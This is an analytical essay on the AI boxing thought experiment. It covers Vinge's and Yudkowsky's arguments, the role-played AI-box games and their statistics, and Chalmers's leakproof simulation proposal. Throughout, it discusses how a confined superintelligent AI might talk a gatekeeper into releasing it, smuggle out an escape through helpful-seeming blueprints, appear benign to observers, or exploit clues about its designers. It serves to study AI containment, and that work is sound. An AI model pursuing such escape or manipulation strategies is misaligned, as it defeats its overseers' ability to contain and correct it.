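# The AI boxing thought experiment: what it assumes about the system's knowledge and what it shows about containment

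## What is the AI boxing thought experiment?

In the AI boxing thought experiment, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person runs on a computer whose only link to the rest of the world is a text connection to one human guard. The guard can let the system out but firmly intends not to, and only has to keep refusing. Proponents of the argument expect the guard to give in anyway, because a system that capable would find something to write that changed the guard's mind.

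Writers call the sealed arrangement a box and the guard a gatekeeper. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, describes boxing as an attempt to isolate a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. Letting the system out could mean connecting it to the internet, giving it machinery to operate or copying it to an ordinary computer, and the argument is much the same in each case. The thought experiment also led to a role-playing game in which one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and some gatekeepers opened the box.

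### What the box was for

The proposal to box an AI came before the argument against it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would be the last invention they need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The engineer Eric Drexler did not want to rely on docility. He argued that people could confine such machines physically or by rules, examine their output, and use it safely. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) recounts both positions and treats Drexler's proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

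Drexler, then, sees the box as a way to get useful results from a system while keeping it contained. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had a more modest version of this hope in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), which addresses a confinement problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers. He suggested that his protocol for a more secure box might delay the bad effects of a superintelligence while people continued to benefit from the system.

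Other writers have wanted a box in which to test a system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) considers a research team that has built an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) and does not yet know what it can do or is disposed to do. Since accidents and defects could make the AGI dangerous, a prudent team would test it before using it, and would need a contained place to run the tests.

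A box used for testing has to hold only until the testers have reached a decision about the system, while a box used for getting work out of the system has to hold for as long as anyone wants its answers. Both need a channel to the outside, because testers learn very little about a system whose outputs they never see, and an answer can't help cure a disease if nobody reads it. Removing the text link would eliminate the risk of persuasion, but it would also remove the reason for building the system. The gatekeeper in the thought experiment is therefore a necessary part of the design.

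### Two early statements

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In response to Drexler, he argued that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He supported this with a scenario in which you are shut in your house with only limited data access to the outside and to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

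If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds for the masters. When a master spends ten seconds typing a short reply, the prisoner waits nearly four months for it. The prisoner can fit ten years of planning into a little over five minutes of the masters' time. To the masters, the conversation would seem like a brief exchange with someone who always had an excellent answer ready.

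Vinge calls this fast-thinking kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". He distinguishes it from a strong kind, which would be a better mind and not just a faster one. A dog's mind run at very high speed, for example, might gain no human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. The story of the house uses the weak kind. Vinge thinks an ordinary human intellect with enough time could escape, and that anything stronger would only make matters worse for the masters.

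The prisoner in the story also has knowledge of the outside world, which speed alone does not provide. In five minutes of their own time, the masters can send a couple of hundred words at an ordinary typing speed. The prisoner therefore has an enormous amount of time to think but hardly any new material to think about, unless the limited data access includes something substantial to read. Nearly everything the prisoner knows about the masters must date from before the confinement or come from reasoning on very thin evidence. Readers are unlikely to notice this because they supply the missing knowledge themselves. Anyone who imagines being shut in a house already knows what a house is, that there is a street outside, that jailers have worries and wishes, and what sort of advice a jailer might follow. Vinge did not need to argue for any of this because he cast the reader as the prisoner, but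 a machine in the same position would have to get that knowledge from somewhere.

(The passage circulates in two wordings. The one that satchlj, in *satchlj's Shortform*, quotes has the reader "locked in your home", and it drops the mention of rules from the sentence about Drexler. The reasoning about the house is the same in both.)

Vinge responds separately to Drexler's other safeguard, rules built into the machine's own mind. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favor the rivals. This economic argument gets little attention in the boxing literature.

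The second early statement gave the thought experiment its familiar form. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened a web page with a dialogue between two unnamed people. The first asks why the builders of an AI should not keep it in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to the original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but says that a transhuman AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would persuade the programmers to let it out. The second speaker adds that no amount of security on the box would help, because "Humans are not secure."

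The first speaker cannot see how talk alone could get the AI released. The second replies that the AI would make the gatekeeper want to release it, because a mind that works faster and better than a human one could probably take control of a person through typed words alone. The first speaker answers that a person can always say no, and cannot think of anything even a transhuman could say to change that. The second speaker then stops arguing and proposes a trial in a private chat lasting at least two hours, in which the gatekeeper receives ten dollars if the AI stays in the box.

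Neither speaker mentions what the AI knows. The phrase "faster and better" describes how it thinks. A reader may never think to ask whether the AI has read a novel, has been told that it runs on a computer, or has any idea who is typing to it.

### The argument in numbered form

Vinge and Yudkowsky both wrote informally. Set out in steps, the reasoning they share comes to this:

1. The system is far more capable than people.
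2. It wants to get out.
3. It has a two-way channel to someone who can release it.
4. It knows, or can infer, enough to persuade that person.
5. Therefore that person will release it.

Premise 1 is a stipulation, and Yudkowsky's second speaker more or less concedes that the argument fails without it. But it doesn't specify which capabilities "far more capable" covers. The later steps follow only if it includes the ability to predict and influence people, because a system might outdo every living mathematician and still be a poor judge of what a tired guard wants to hear.

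In premise 2, the system "wants" to get out if it pursues a goal that being outside would serve, whether or not it feels anything. One common reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. A box restricts both. *The AGI Containment Problem* applies this idea to testing, arguing that some natural ways of giving an AGI goals would also give it incentives to tamper with its test environment, copy itself elsewhere, or convince its operators to do dangerous things. This claim is weaker than premise 2 because it covers only some ways of giving an AGI goals. A boxed system without such incentives might answer questions for years and never ask to be let out.

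Premise 3 describes the simplest possible box. Yudkowsky's rules for the game let one gatekeeper alone decide whether to release the system, and he lists a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. Because the channel runs both ways, the system can try to persuade the gatekeeper and also learn something from every question the gatekeeper types.

The remaining premise, premise 4, contains two claims. The first is that some message or sequence of messages would move this gatekeeper, and the second is that the system has what it needs to find it. Yudkowsky's first speaker denies the first claim, arguing that if a resolved person can refuse anything, there is no such message to find, however intelligent or well informed the system is. The second speaker thinks that failing to imagine such a message is weak evidence that none exists, since the person imagining is assumed to be less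 capable than the system. That seems right, but it only removes a bad reason for confidence in the gatekeeper and gives no reason to believe that the message exists. Even if it does exist, the second claim needs its own support, because what would work on a particular person depends on facts about that person, and the system has to get those facts somehow.

Premise 5 is also stronger than it needs to be to justify concern. Vinge has "little doubt" and Yudkowsky's speaker says "probably", but even a modest chance of release may be too high for an engineer deciding whether to trust a box. So someone who finds the conclusion overstated can still take the danger seriously.

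### Release and technical breach

A system can get out of a box in two ways. In a release, the gatekeeper decides to let it out. In a technical breach, the system reaches the outside through a flaw in the hardware, the software or their configuration, without anyone's consent. LessWrong lists the two problems separately: whether the builders can prevent the AI from interacting with the world, and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out. The incentives in *The AGI Containment Problem* can be divided the same way. Tampering with the test environment and copying itself elsewhere are breaches or attempted breaches, while influencing the operators is a way to get people to act.

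The boxing argument is about whether an AI could persuade its gatekeeper to release it, which is why Yudkowsky's second speaker can dismiss every improvement to the hardware. Even if engineers built a box with no software bugs and no unintended signals escaping from the machine, the gatekeeper would still have a legitimate way to open it, and the argument would be unaffected. Evidence about breaches therefore doesn't settle the argument in either direction. A system could escape through a badly configured network without being persuasive, and a gatekeeper could still be persuaded to open a box that had passed every intrusion test.

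Yudkowsky defined release narrowly in his rules for the game. The person playing the AI wins only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words in answer to another question does not count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky also assumed that the gatekeeper has both the authority and the physical ability to open the box, and remarked that under lax security a real AI might just persuade a night janitor with a cellphone.

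Vinge's prisoner would lose under these rules, since the masters in his story never decide to free anyone. They take some advice because it looks helpful, and doing so frees the prisoner as a side effect. This falls between an ordinary breach and a release, because a person's own act opens the box but the person has not chosen to open it. Yudkowsky noticed this gap and proposed a variant in which the AI could also win with such a Trojan horse, and a third party would read the chat to judge whether it had.

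A system needs to understand people to persuade someone to release it. To write a blueprint with a hidden second function, it needs to know about materials, machines and what the recipients will do with them, though it could perhaps manage with a crude understanding of the recipients' feelings.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Dividing the knowledge in premise 4 into five kinds is useful because the word "enough" makes it sound like a single quantity.

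- Knowledge of its situation: that there is an outside at all, and that the system is confined and could be elsewhere.
- Knowledge of people in general: human language, and how people tend to reason, feel, trust, bargain and tire.
- Knowledge of the particular gatekeeper: this person's convictions, worries, habits and authority.
- Knowledge of the outside world, both physical and computing: what machines, networks and institutions exist there, and how they work.
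- Knowledge of its own construction: what sort of program it is, what it runs on, and how its builders made it.

A system may know a great deal about people in general but little about its guard, the present-day world or its own situation. Suppose a laboratory trains a system only on English novels printed before 1900, seals it behind a text terminal, and has a guard named Marta ask it about their plots. The system may learn a lot about people from the thousands of proposals, quarrels and deceptions it has read, and it can write a moving letter. It knows nothing about Marta when she first types, and learns a little with each message. It knows about railways and gaslight but not computers. The novels don't describe how it was built, so it has no particular reason to think that it is a program. It may not realize that it is confined either, since nothing it has read describes a situation like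 its own. If Marta asked what it wanted, it might write an affecting speech on behalf of some character, but it would be unlikely to ask her for a network connection.

If the novels were replaced with chip manuals, textbooks on operating systems and the system's own source code, the system might work out quite quickly that it is a program running under restrictions, and it would know a good deal about what lies outside them. But it would have read nothing about guilt or gratitude, and it would know Marta only as a source of character strings with irregular delays. The system that read novels would be much better equipped to persuade her, though it would have much less idea what to persuade her of.

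The example also shows that the premises depend on one another. Under premise 2, the system wants to get out, which it can hardly do without some idea that there is an outside. The system therefore needs knowledge of its situation both to persuade someone to release it and to have the goal of getting out. Someone who doubts that a boxed system would have that knowledge has reason to doubt two of the premises.

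## What did the role-played games show?

Yudkowsky's web page proposed a trial to settle the disagreement, and he had already run it twice when he published the page. In March 2002 he played the AI and Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 if he kept the AI in. In July he played the AI again, with David McFadzean as gatekeeper and $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, announced the two games on July 6 to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Other pairs of players have tried the game since.

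### How the game works

In the games with Russell and McFadzean, the only rules were that the players would talk for at least two hours and keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote the longer protocol after the second game, so the gatekeepers in these two games, which produced the best-known results, had not seen the published rules when they played. He reports that he voluntarily followed the AI player's part of the protocol both times and wishes he had thought to set out the gatekeeper's part earlier.

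Under those rules, which keep the private text chat and the two-hour minimum, the AI player may lie and ignore the usual ethical limits on persuasion, but can't offer real bribes or make real threats. The only real money involved is a small sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI. The gatekeeper may resist with logic or illogic, refuse outright, or drop out of character, but can't stop talking or turn away from the screen before the time is up. A release counts only if it is voluntary, and the gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules. Yudkowsky suggests that the players announce the game and the stake publicly beforehand. Afterwards they report who won, and neither reveals anything else unless both agree.

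Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove if the AI player might be lying about following it. Yudkowsky replied in a message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, because it is the gatekeeper who has to write to the list and admit to letting the AI out. He said he meant the game to show people like the first speaker in his dialogue that they were wrong. His policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them.

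### The later games

Yudkowsky later played three more games that he never added to the web page. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), people had begun to offer him thousands of dollars to play, such as $5,000 if he could convince them to let him out. He checked that each gatekeeper could afford to lose the money. He won the first game, lost the next two, and then stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into" when he started to lose. He had designed the game for people who were sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, but these gatekeepers seemed to him to be curious instead.

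Other players have also reported mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning one game in each role. As gatekeeper he kept Fjoelsvider in the box, and as the AI he persuaded SoundLogic to release him. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in their guidelines for containment software, date the post to September 5, 2013. Tuxedage had lost a game that January, and he lost two more later in September. He told readers that gatekeepers should win by default and that a victory for the AI was the exception.

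SoundLogic didn't defend the release afterwards. When a reader asked, SoundLogic said it had been more than a momentary lapse and might be better described as a phase. The rules don't let a gatekeeper reverse a release, and with a real box, regret might come too late to matter.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (datawitch, 2024) is the fullest recent account by a losing gatekeeper. Before the game, datawitch thought she could not lose to someone of roughly her own abilities, because the rules let her keep refusing whatever her opponent wrote. After about four hours of conversation, she let the AI out. The players had put up no money and hadn't announced the game publicly, though she had told a few friends. The AI player, Ra, was her housemate and knew her well.

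AI players have also lost many games. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes its writer's loss as the AI player despite preparing a new strategy. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* reports another AI player's loss to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

The largest series of games is the hardest to use as evidence. LessWrong's older entry on boxing lists 26 games in which Justin Corwin played the AI, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. It reports that he and Yudkowsky got out in many but not all of their games, but it doesn't say how many Corwin won. Tuxedage, another keen player, wrote in 2013 that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI. That leaves out Corwin, so even Tuxedage apparently had no complete record to consult.

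### Three releases in five games

Yudkowsky's own games are the only series here with a full count. The AI was released in three of the five games, but five games are too few to support a figure as precise as 60% for how often the AI gets out.

Suppose that every game had the same chance *p* of ending in release and that no game affected another. An exact 95% interval then contains the values of *p* that the result doesn't rule out. Its lower end is the value at which three or more releases in five games would happen only 2.5% of the time:

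10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.147.

Its upper end is the value at which three or fewer releases would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.947.

The interval for how often gatekeepers give in runs from about 15% to about 95%, so the result is consistent with gatekeepers who usually refuse as well as those who almost always give in.

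Even that is too generous, because the calculation assumes independent games and randomly chosen players. Yudkowsky played the AI every time and could learn from each game. The second gatekeeper knew that the first had given in, and told Yudkowsky that this didn't amount to a proof. All the gatekeepers had either argued for boxing in public or offered money, so they don't represent the public or laboratory staff. Yudkowsky also decided when to stop. If he had stopped after his third game, he would have been released in all three, and the same method would have given an interval from 29% to 100%.

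The five games can't show whether $10 was too little to make a gatekeeper try. The first two games, which had small stakes, both ended in release, compared with one of the three with large stakes, but that difference could easily be luck. If the three releases had fallen at random among the five games, there would have been a 30% chance that the first two games both ended in release. The gatekeepers' convictions also changed along with the stakes, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered, if either did. On Yudkowsky's account, one gatekeeper did give in with thousands of dollars at stake.

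Adding everyone else's games wouldn't help much, because players choose which games to report. A reader of datawitch's post raised this problem and mentioned having "predictably" won as gatekeeper without reporting it. If the AI got out in 5 games out of 100, and players wrote about every release but only one refusal in ten, readers would hear of 5 releases and 9 or 10 refusals. They might conclude that the AI wins about a third of the time.

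One of datawitch's readers offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could talk him or her into a release. Anyone who accepted would profit on average if the chance of release were above about 9%. It would be rash to accept on the basis of Yudkowsky's games, even though the interval from them lies wholly above that figure. The new gatekeeper would be a stranger with a lot of money to lose, and how such a person would behave can't be inferred from those five games.

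### Secrecy and stakes

Even if the players were unusual, a single genuine release would disprove the claim that no determined gatekeeper could ever give in to words on a screen. But outsiders have no transcript they can use to check whether a release was genuine.

Yudkowsky explained the secrecy to the mailing list on July 9, 2002. He didn't want people to read the transcript and say it wouldn't have convinced them. He thought that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. In 2008 he added that he had done it "the hard way," without using a clever trick or bribing the other player.

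Yudkowsky predicted that people who read the details of a game would say they would never have done what the gatekeeper did. After pinkgothic (2015) published the details of one in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, a reader recalled this prediction and then reacted that way. The reader may well have been right, because an exchange that persuades one gatekeeper may not persuade another. Defending secrecy on the ground that readers deceive themselves requires assuming that such readers are usually wrong, and the games provide no way to check this.

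Players have had a more ordinary reason for keeping the logs private. One of the two players in the 2024 game said the conversation contained many things he or she wouldn't want posted on a forum, and that it would have gone differently if they had expected to publish it. A gatekeeper who knows that strangers will read the log has another reason to refuse, because his or her reputation is at stake, and both players may hold back personal matters.

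Critics argue that keeping transcripts secret can hide problems other than fraud. For example, a gatekeeper might release the AI in the game because he wants the public to take AI more seriously. He would have followed the letter of the rules, and the report of the game would be true, but his decision would not show whether he would open a real box. The gatekeeper's final authority over the rules does not prevent this, because the gatekeeper is the source of the problem. A transcript might reveal his motive, or a flaw in the game that neither player had noticed. The builders of a real box could also let their gatekeepers study transcripts of earlier sessions, which the secrecy rule prevents in the game.

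Two proposals would have partly addressed this difficulty. In 2002 Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for keeping the AI in, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and said he would suggest it next time. More than twenty years later, one of datawitch's readers proposed that a trusted person read the log and answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the AI player had paid the gatekeeper. Something similar happened in Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic, where a third person read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That check makes a bribe less likely, but it doesn't show how seriously SoundLogic took the pretense.

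The pretense matters because every gatekeeper knows that no real AI will be released, so a player who gives in loses little, perhaps some money. A guard who believed that the same words might lead to a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to refuse. datawitch replied that the gatekeeper's task is also much easier in the game, because she had to last only two hours rather than years of working days, and her opponent was only human. Both differences seem real, and they have opposite effects on the AI player's chances, but nobody has measured the size of either effect. datawitch concluded that a victory for the AI player was "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could persuade a guard to release it.

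### "Unscientific"

Yampolskiy wrote in *Leakproofing the Singularity* that careful analysis of the protocol showed the games to be "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement."

The second half of the charge is true, and Yudkowsky had said as much to Wiik. But an experimenter can hope for one result and still design a test that can produce the opposite, as Yudkowsky's did twice. In his protocol, he even allows that one side may have no chance of winning, and calls that a legitimate answer to the question.

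The game's design favors the AI player in some respects. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may answer that the week has passed, though the gatekeeper has had no extra time to think. Gatekeepers also can't consult real friends, though they can ask the AI player to refute advice from imaginary ones. Someone guarding a real box could take a night to consider a proposal and discuss it with colleagues, and the system's builders could require this.

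Yudkowsky had conceded the "unscientific" charge a decade earlier. On his page, he describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence," though he often calls the game an experiment, and he leaves readers to decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing. They are probably better than nothing as evidence against the claim he was attacking, which was itself only a report of what people could and couldn't imagine.

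Later papers have been less careful. Yampolskiy co-wrote *The AGI Containment Problem*, which cites Yudkowsky's success, says that others replicated it, and infers that developers shouldn't allow two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence. The passage omits the refusals, but its advice is still reasonable because a developer can sensibly guard against persuasion that works only occasionally. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, presents the games as an experiment to validate the concern that an AI might find and exploit weaknesses in its confinement to communicate with the outside. If those weaknesses are flaws in hardware or software, the games can't provide evidence about them.

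### The knowledge that the AI player starts with

Suppose the critics are wrong on every point, and several people determined to keep the box shut really did open it for a human opponent. Proponents then argue that a superintelligence would do at least as well, because it would be better than the human at everything that matters. datawitch reasoned this way after her defeat, and listed speed, intelligence, time and knowledge among the advantages a superintelligence would have over Ra. Speed and intelligence follow from the stipulation that the system is far more capable than people, and its keepers might well give it time, but the stipulation doesn't imply that it has the knowledge.

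Human AI players know a great deal before the game begins. They have lived among people, they speak the gatekeeper's language, and they usually belong to the same small community. They know from experience how guilt and boredom feel. They also know what the internet and a laboratory are, and what news the gatekeeper has probably read that week. And they know that they are playing a boxed AI, that the person reading their messages can release them, and what that person has to type to do so.

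The protocol adds knowledge that no human has. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply announce that here it is, and both players then treat the cure as real. Yudkowsky included this rule to stop gatekeepers from ending the discussion with demands that a human can't meet. As a stand-in for superhuman ability it is reasonable. But finding a cure takes data about cells, drugs and patients as well as intelligence, and the rule supplies those too. (In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), forum members disagree about how far the rule reaches.)

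The AI player also decides what the simulated AI is and how its builders made it. A gatekeeper can't object that the builders programmed the AI to kill people unless the AI player has made that part of the story. If the gatekeeper tests the cure or inspects the source code, the AI player reports the result. Yudkowsky justifies this rule for the source code by assuming that the AI is advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. A real system in a box might not know how its builders made it, and it wouldn't get to decide what their tests showed. The protocol still allows the gatekeeper to be unmoved by any of this and to refuse to release the AI even after accepting that the cure works.

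The AI player therefore starts the game with four of the five kinds of knowledge that premise 4 may require: knowledge of the system's situation, of people in general, of the outside world and of the system's own construction. A release in the game can't show that a boxed system would have any of these, because every AI player has had them from the start.

Knowledge of the particular gatekeeper is a partial exception, since the rules don't provide it and the amount varies from game to game. Ra had lived with datawitch. Yudkowsky knew at least that his first two gatekeepers favored boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. Tuxedage refuses to play against friends, and warns gatekeepers that a friend in the AI's role would know more about them and could tailor the arguments better. A contributor to *AI in a box*, a 2011 forum thread, thought it unlikely that Yudkowsky's argument depended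 on the individual, because he would have struggled to draw much information out of the other player. The reported games are too few and too haphazard to test whether knowing the gatekeeper helps, but a few hundred games with AI players randomly assigned to friends or strangers could.

datawitch came close to the underlying problem when she considered Ra's advantage over her. Ra knew her well, she wrote, but so would an AI that could read every chat log in which she had confided in a friend. That is true of an AI with access to the logs. Whether a system in a box would have such access depends on what its builders let it read, before they sealed it or afterwards.

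Colin Hales had raised the same difficulty on the mailing list the day after Yudkowsky announced the games. He wrote that an AI able to understand its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never be confined in the first place. Yudkowsky replied that he mostly agreed. He expected people to keep proposing other arrangements, such as using a sealed laboratory as a larger box, or confining an AI only after training it with exposure to the outside. He thought these proposals would be moot if one could clearly demonstrate that people can't keep the AI in. But his games could demonstrate this only for an AI that already understood its jailer, and Hales was asking how a boxed system would gain that understanding.

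## What would the system have to know to talk its way out?

Hales asked in 2002 how a boxed system would come to understand its jailer. The fullest answer is in section 7 of the philosopher David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). Chalmers wants people to study very capable AI systems before giving them access to our world, and suggests building them in a computer-simulated world that their makers can observe. He then removes the system's sources of information about people one at a time and considers at each stage whether it could still get out.

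Chalmers uses three levels of machine intelligence. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The scale assumes that intelligence is comparable across very different systems, which Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument. He also stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence, so Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner wouldn't qualify as AI+. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), however, he allows that speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++.

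None of these definitions includes knowledge. People outwit mice easily, but they have lived alongside mice for thousands of years, and anyone who baits a trap benefits from what others have learned. A genius who had never seen or heard of a rodent wouldn't know what bait to use.

### A system that can talk

Chalmers begins with a system that knows people exist and can communicate with them. An AI+ could try to persuade them by describing what it would do in our world, such as curing diseases or saving people who would otherwise die within months. With some understanding of human psychology, it would have other ways to persuade them. Chalmers thinks the task is straightforward for an AI++, and writes that if it wants to leave, "it will." It would reverse-engineer human psychology, work out which communications were likely to win it access, and use them.

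Even offering a cure requires a fair amount of knowledge. The system has to know that there is a world outside, that people there fall ill and don't want to die, and that its listener can grant access. It could learn all of this from conversation. Anyone who asks it about a disease reveals that the disease exists and that somebody cares about it. The system can also study the gatekeeper directly, because each reply shows how the gatekeeper reacted to the last message.

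Chalmers treats an understanding of psychology as an extra that an AI+ may or may not have, but as something an AI++ will produce for itself. The latter assumption is reasonable when the system can question a person, but it can obscure the fact that the person is supplying the evidence.

The step from understanding the gatekeeper to being released is weaker. It requires that some message would persuade this particular person, which Yudkowsky's first speaker denied. Chalmers offers no separate argument for this step, though he cites Yudkowsky's games in a footnote. Two of the five gatekeepers in those games refused to release the system, so the games are a poor basis for "it will."

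### Texts without conversation

Suppose the makers never communicate with the system but leave it a library. Chalmers thinks an AI++ with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology. It could then act within its own world in a way that would lead anyone observing it to let it out.

From a large enough library, the system could learn about people in general and the outside world. It might also come to suspect that it is in a simulation, since people have written about simulations. But it would not learn who the gatekeeper was. It also wouldn't know whether anyone was watching or ever find out how an observer had reacted, so it couldn't correct a mistake. Novelists work under similar conditions, and although they do move readers they have never met, any given novel fails to move many of its readers.

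The system might not need to be emotionally persuasive, though. In Chalmers's proposal, the makers watch the system to see whether it is benign, and they may give it access if they decide that it is. To seem benign, the system needs an idea of what people regard as harm, which human texts discuss at length, but very little knowledge of any individual. This makes release more plausible than if the system had to persuade a guard determined to refuse. Getting released still isn't obviously easy, because the makers can examine the system's internal processing as well as its behavior in many different environments.

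### Clues in the design of the world

Even if the makers provide no texts either, they have still designed the world, and Chalmers thinks some inferences from its design are unavoidable. He advises them to minimize the world's quirks and any hint that it was designed. He thinks an AI++ might well find hints they missed, and might use them to devise a way out. In a footnote, he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who search their world for evidence of their creators' weaknesses.

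Suppose that every distance in the simulated world is a whole number of thousandths of some basic unit. A careful inhabitant might conclude that somebody who counts in tens had rounded the numbers to save computing power. The inhabitant would then have evidence of a maker with limited resources, but would still have almost no idea whether the maker was lonely, took orders from someone else, or felt sorry for simulated creatures.

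The footnote's "weaknesses" include flaws in the makers' programming, which might allow a technical breach, and flaws in their judgment, which might lead them to release the system. Clues in the design seem much more likely to reveal the programming flaws. However, Chalmers largely sets breaches aside by supposing that the makers choose laws of nature under which nothing done inside the world can open a way out. He contrasts this with the film *The Matrix*, in which taking a red pill does open one. If those laws hold, the system has to get the people watching it to let it out, and it knows little about them.

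The makers could also hide from the system how it was built. Chalmers describes a design in which one process runs the world's physics and a separate process runs the minds. Inhabitants who examined their bodies would presumably find no brains, and he thinks they would probably become dualists, who believe that mind and body are distinct. They would have trouble improving themselves unless the makers gave them special access to their own cognitive processes. So an inhabitant could investigate its world skillfully and still not learn what kind of program it was.

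### The bare possibility of designers

Finally, Chalmers writes that even without the hints, an AI++ might devise strategies for getting out "on the bare possibility that designers of various sorts designed them." He spends only one sentence on this idea and gives no example.

The system now shares no language with people and has no evidence that they exist. It has its own mind, its own world, and the idea that somebody might have made both. It would have no reason to try to leave unless it also had a goal that something outside its world might help it achieve, and it can only guess that there is an outside.

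One reading of Chalmers's sentence makes it very plausible. Let *R*(*s*, *d*) mean that behavior *s* would get the system released by designers of sort *d*. Perhaps everyone can be moved by something, in which case:

for every *d*, there is an *s* such that *R*(*s*, *d*).

But the system doesn't know what sort of designers it has. To be sure of getting out, it would need a single behavior that works on all of them:

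there is an *s* such that, for every *d*, *R*(*s*, *d*).

The second statement doesn't follow from the first, just as every lock having a key doesn't mean that one key opens every lock.

The system could settle for a gamble. Suppose it considers laying out stones in a pattern of prime numbers to show any observer that it is intelligent and suspects it is being watched. It estimates a 1% chance that curious designers are watching, who would release it half the time, and a 1% chance that nervous designers are watching, who would shut it down. Otherwise, there are no designers or nobody is looking. The display therefore has an estimated 0.5% chance of getting it released and a 1% chance of getting it destroyed. The display would look much better if the system thought curious designers were ten times as likely as nervous ones, but it has observed nothing that would help it choose between these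 estimates. Whichever it uses, the display will fail if its designers are nervous.

Chalmers could reply that the probabilities aren't arbitrary. Whoever runs a simulated world must have computers and presumably has a purpose, which probably involves looking at the results. An AI++ might infer from this what kinds of creatures build computers, and then what such creatures tend to want, though it's hard to say how much it could infer from so little. The system could also try many behaviors, since one that nobody notices may do it no harm. These replies make escape more plausible, but they don't show that it's likely.

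People may be in a similar position. *Bursting out of Confinement* (Wood 2023) asks whether an AI could escape its human creators and whether humans could escape from our universe to meet the "simulators" who made it. It is fair to put this comparison to Chalmers, who takes seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. People have speculated about their makers for thousands of years and reached incompatible conclusions about what those makers would want from them. As far as anyone knows, nobody has got out. This is weak evidence about an AI++, which is supposed to exceed us as we exceed mice, and there may be no simulators to persuade. It is better evidence about systems near the human level, which would probably get no further than we have if they knew only that they might be in a simulation.

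A system can also be released without planning anything. If its makers decide it is benign, they may give it access to our world even if it never suspected they existed. It needs to know about them only if it is to bring about the release itself.

Chalmers's wording becomes more cautious as he removes the system's information. The system that talks "will" leave and the system with texts can "easily" model us, but the systems with only clues or a bare possibility "might" find a way. Yet he concludes that any superintelligence in a virtual world that wanted to get out would almost certainly manage it. His cases support that conclusion, at most, for systems that have conversation or texts. He may also think, plausibly, that no real makers would manage to keep all other information out, but then his conclusion depends on the makers' mistakes as well as on the system's intelligence.

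### Leaking in and leaking out

Chalmers calls a simulated world that leaks nothing "impossible, or at least pointless." Its makers want to observe what happens inside, and when they do, information from the simulation reaches and affects them. They could prevent this only by never looking, and then they would learn nothing from building it.

He also concludes that the makers must stop information from leaking in, so they shouldn't communicate with the systems or give them information about people. He had already stressed this in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. A blog report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules as simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, and going slow. In the 2010 article, "no external input" became "minimize input," which fits his admission that the design of a world inevitably carries some information about its designers.

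The blog report adds that the systems must not be able to discern how observers react to them. This is harder than staying silent, because makers can also reveal their reactions by changing the world in response to what they see. Some changes may be safe. Chalmers suggests slowing the simulation's clock if the makers want more time, and in his reply he accepts that a uniform change in speed might be undetectable from inside. Selection is a more serious problem. Chalmers thinks makers can influence a system's values by rewarding certain behavior or by breeding new systems from those that behave well. Either way, the makers' preferences shape the system even if nobody sends it a message.

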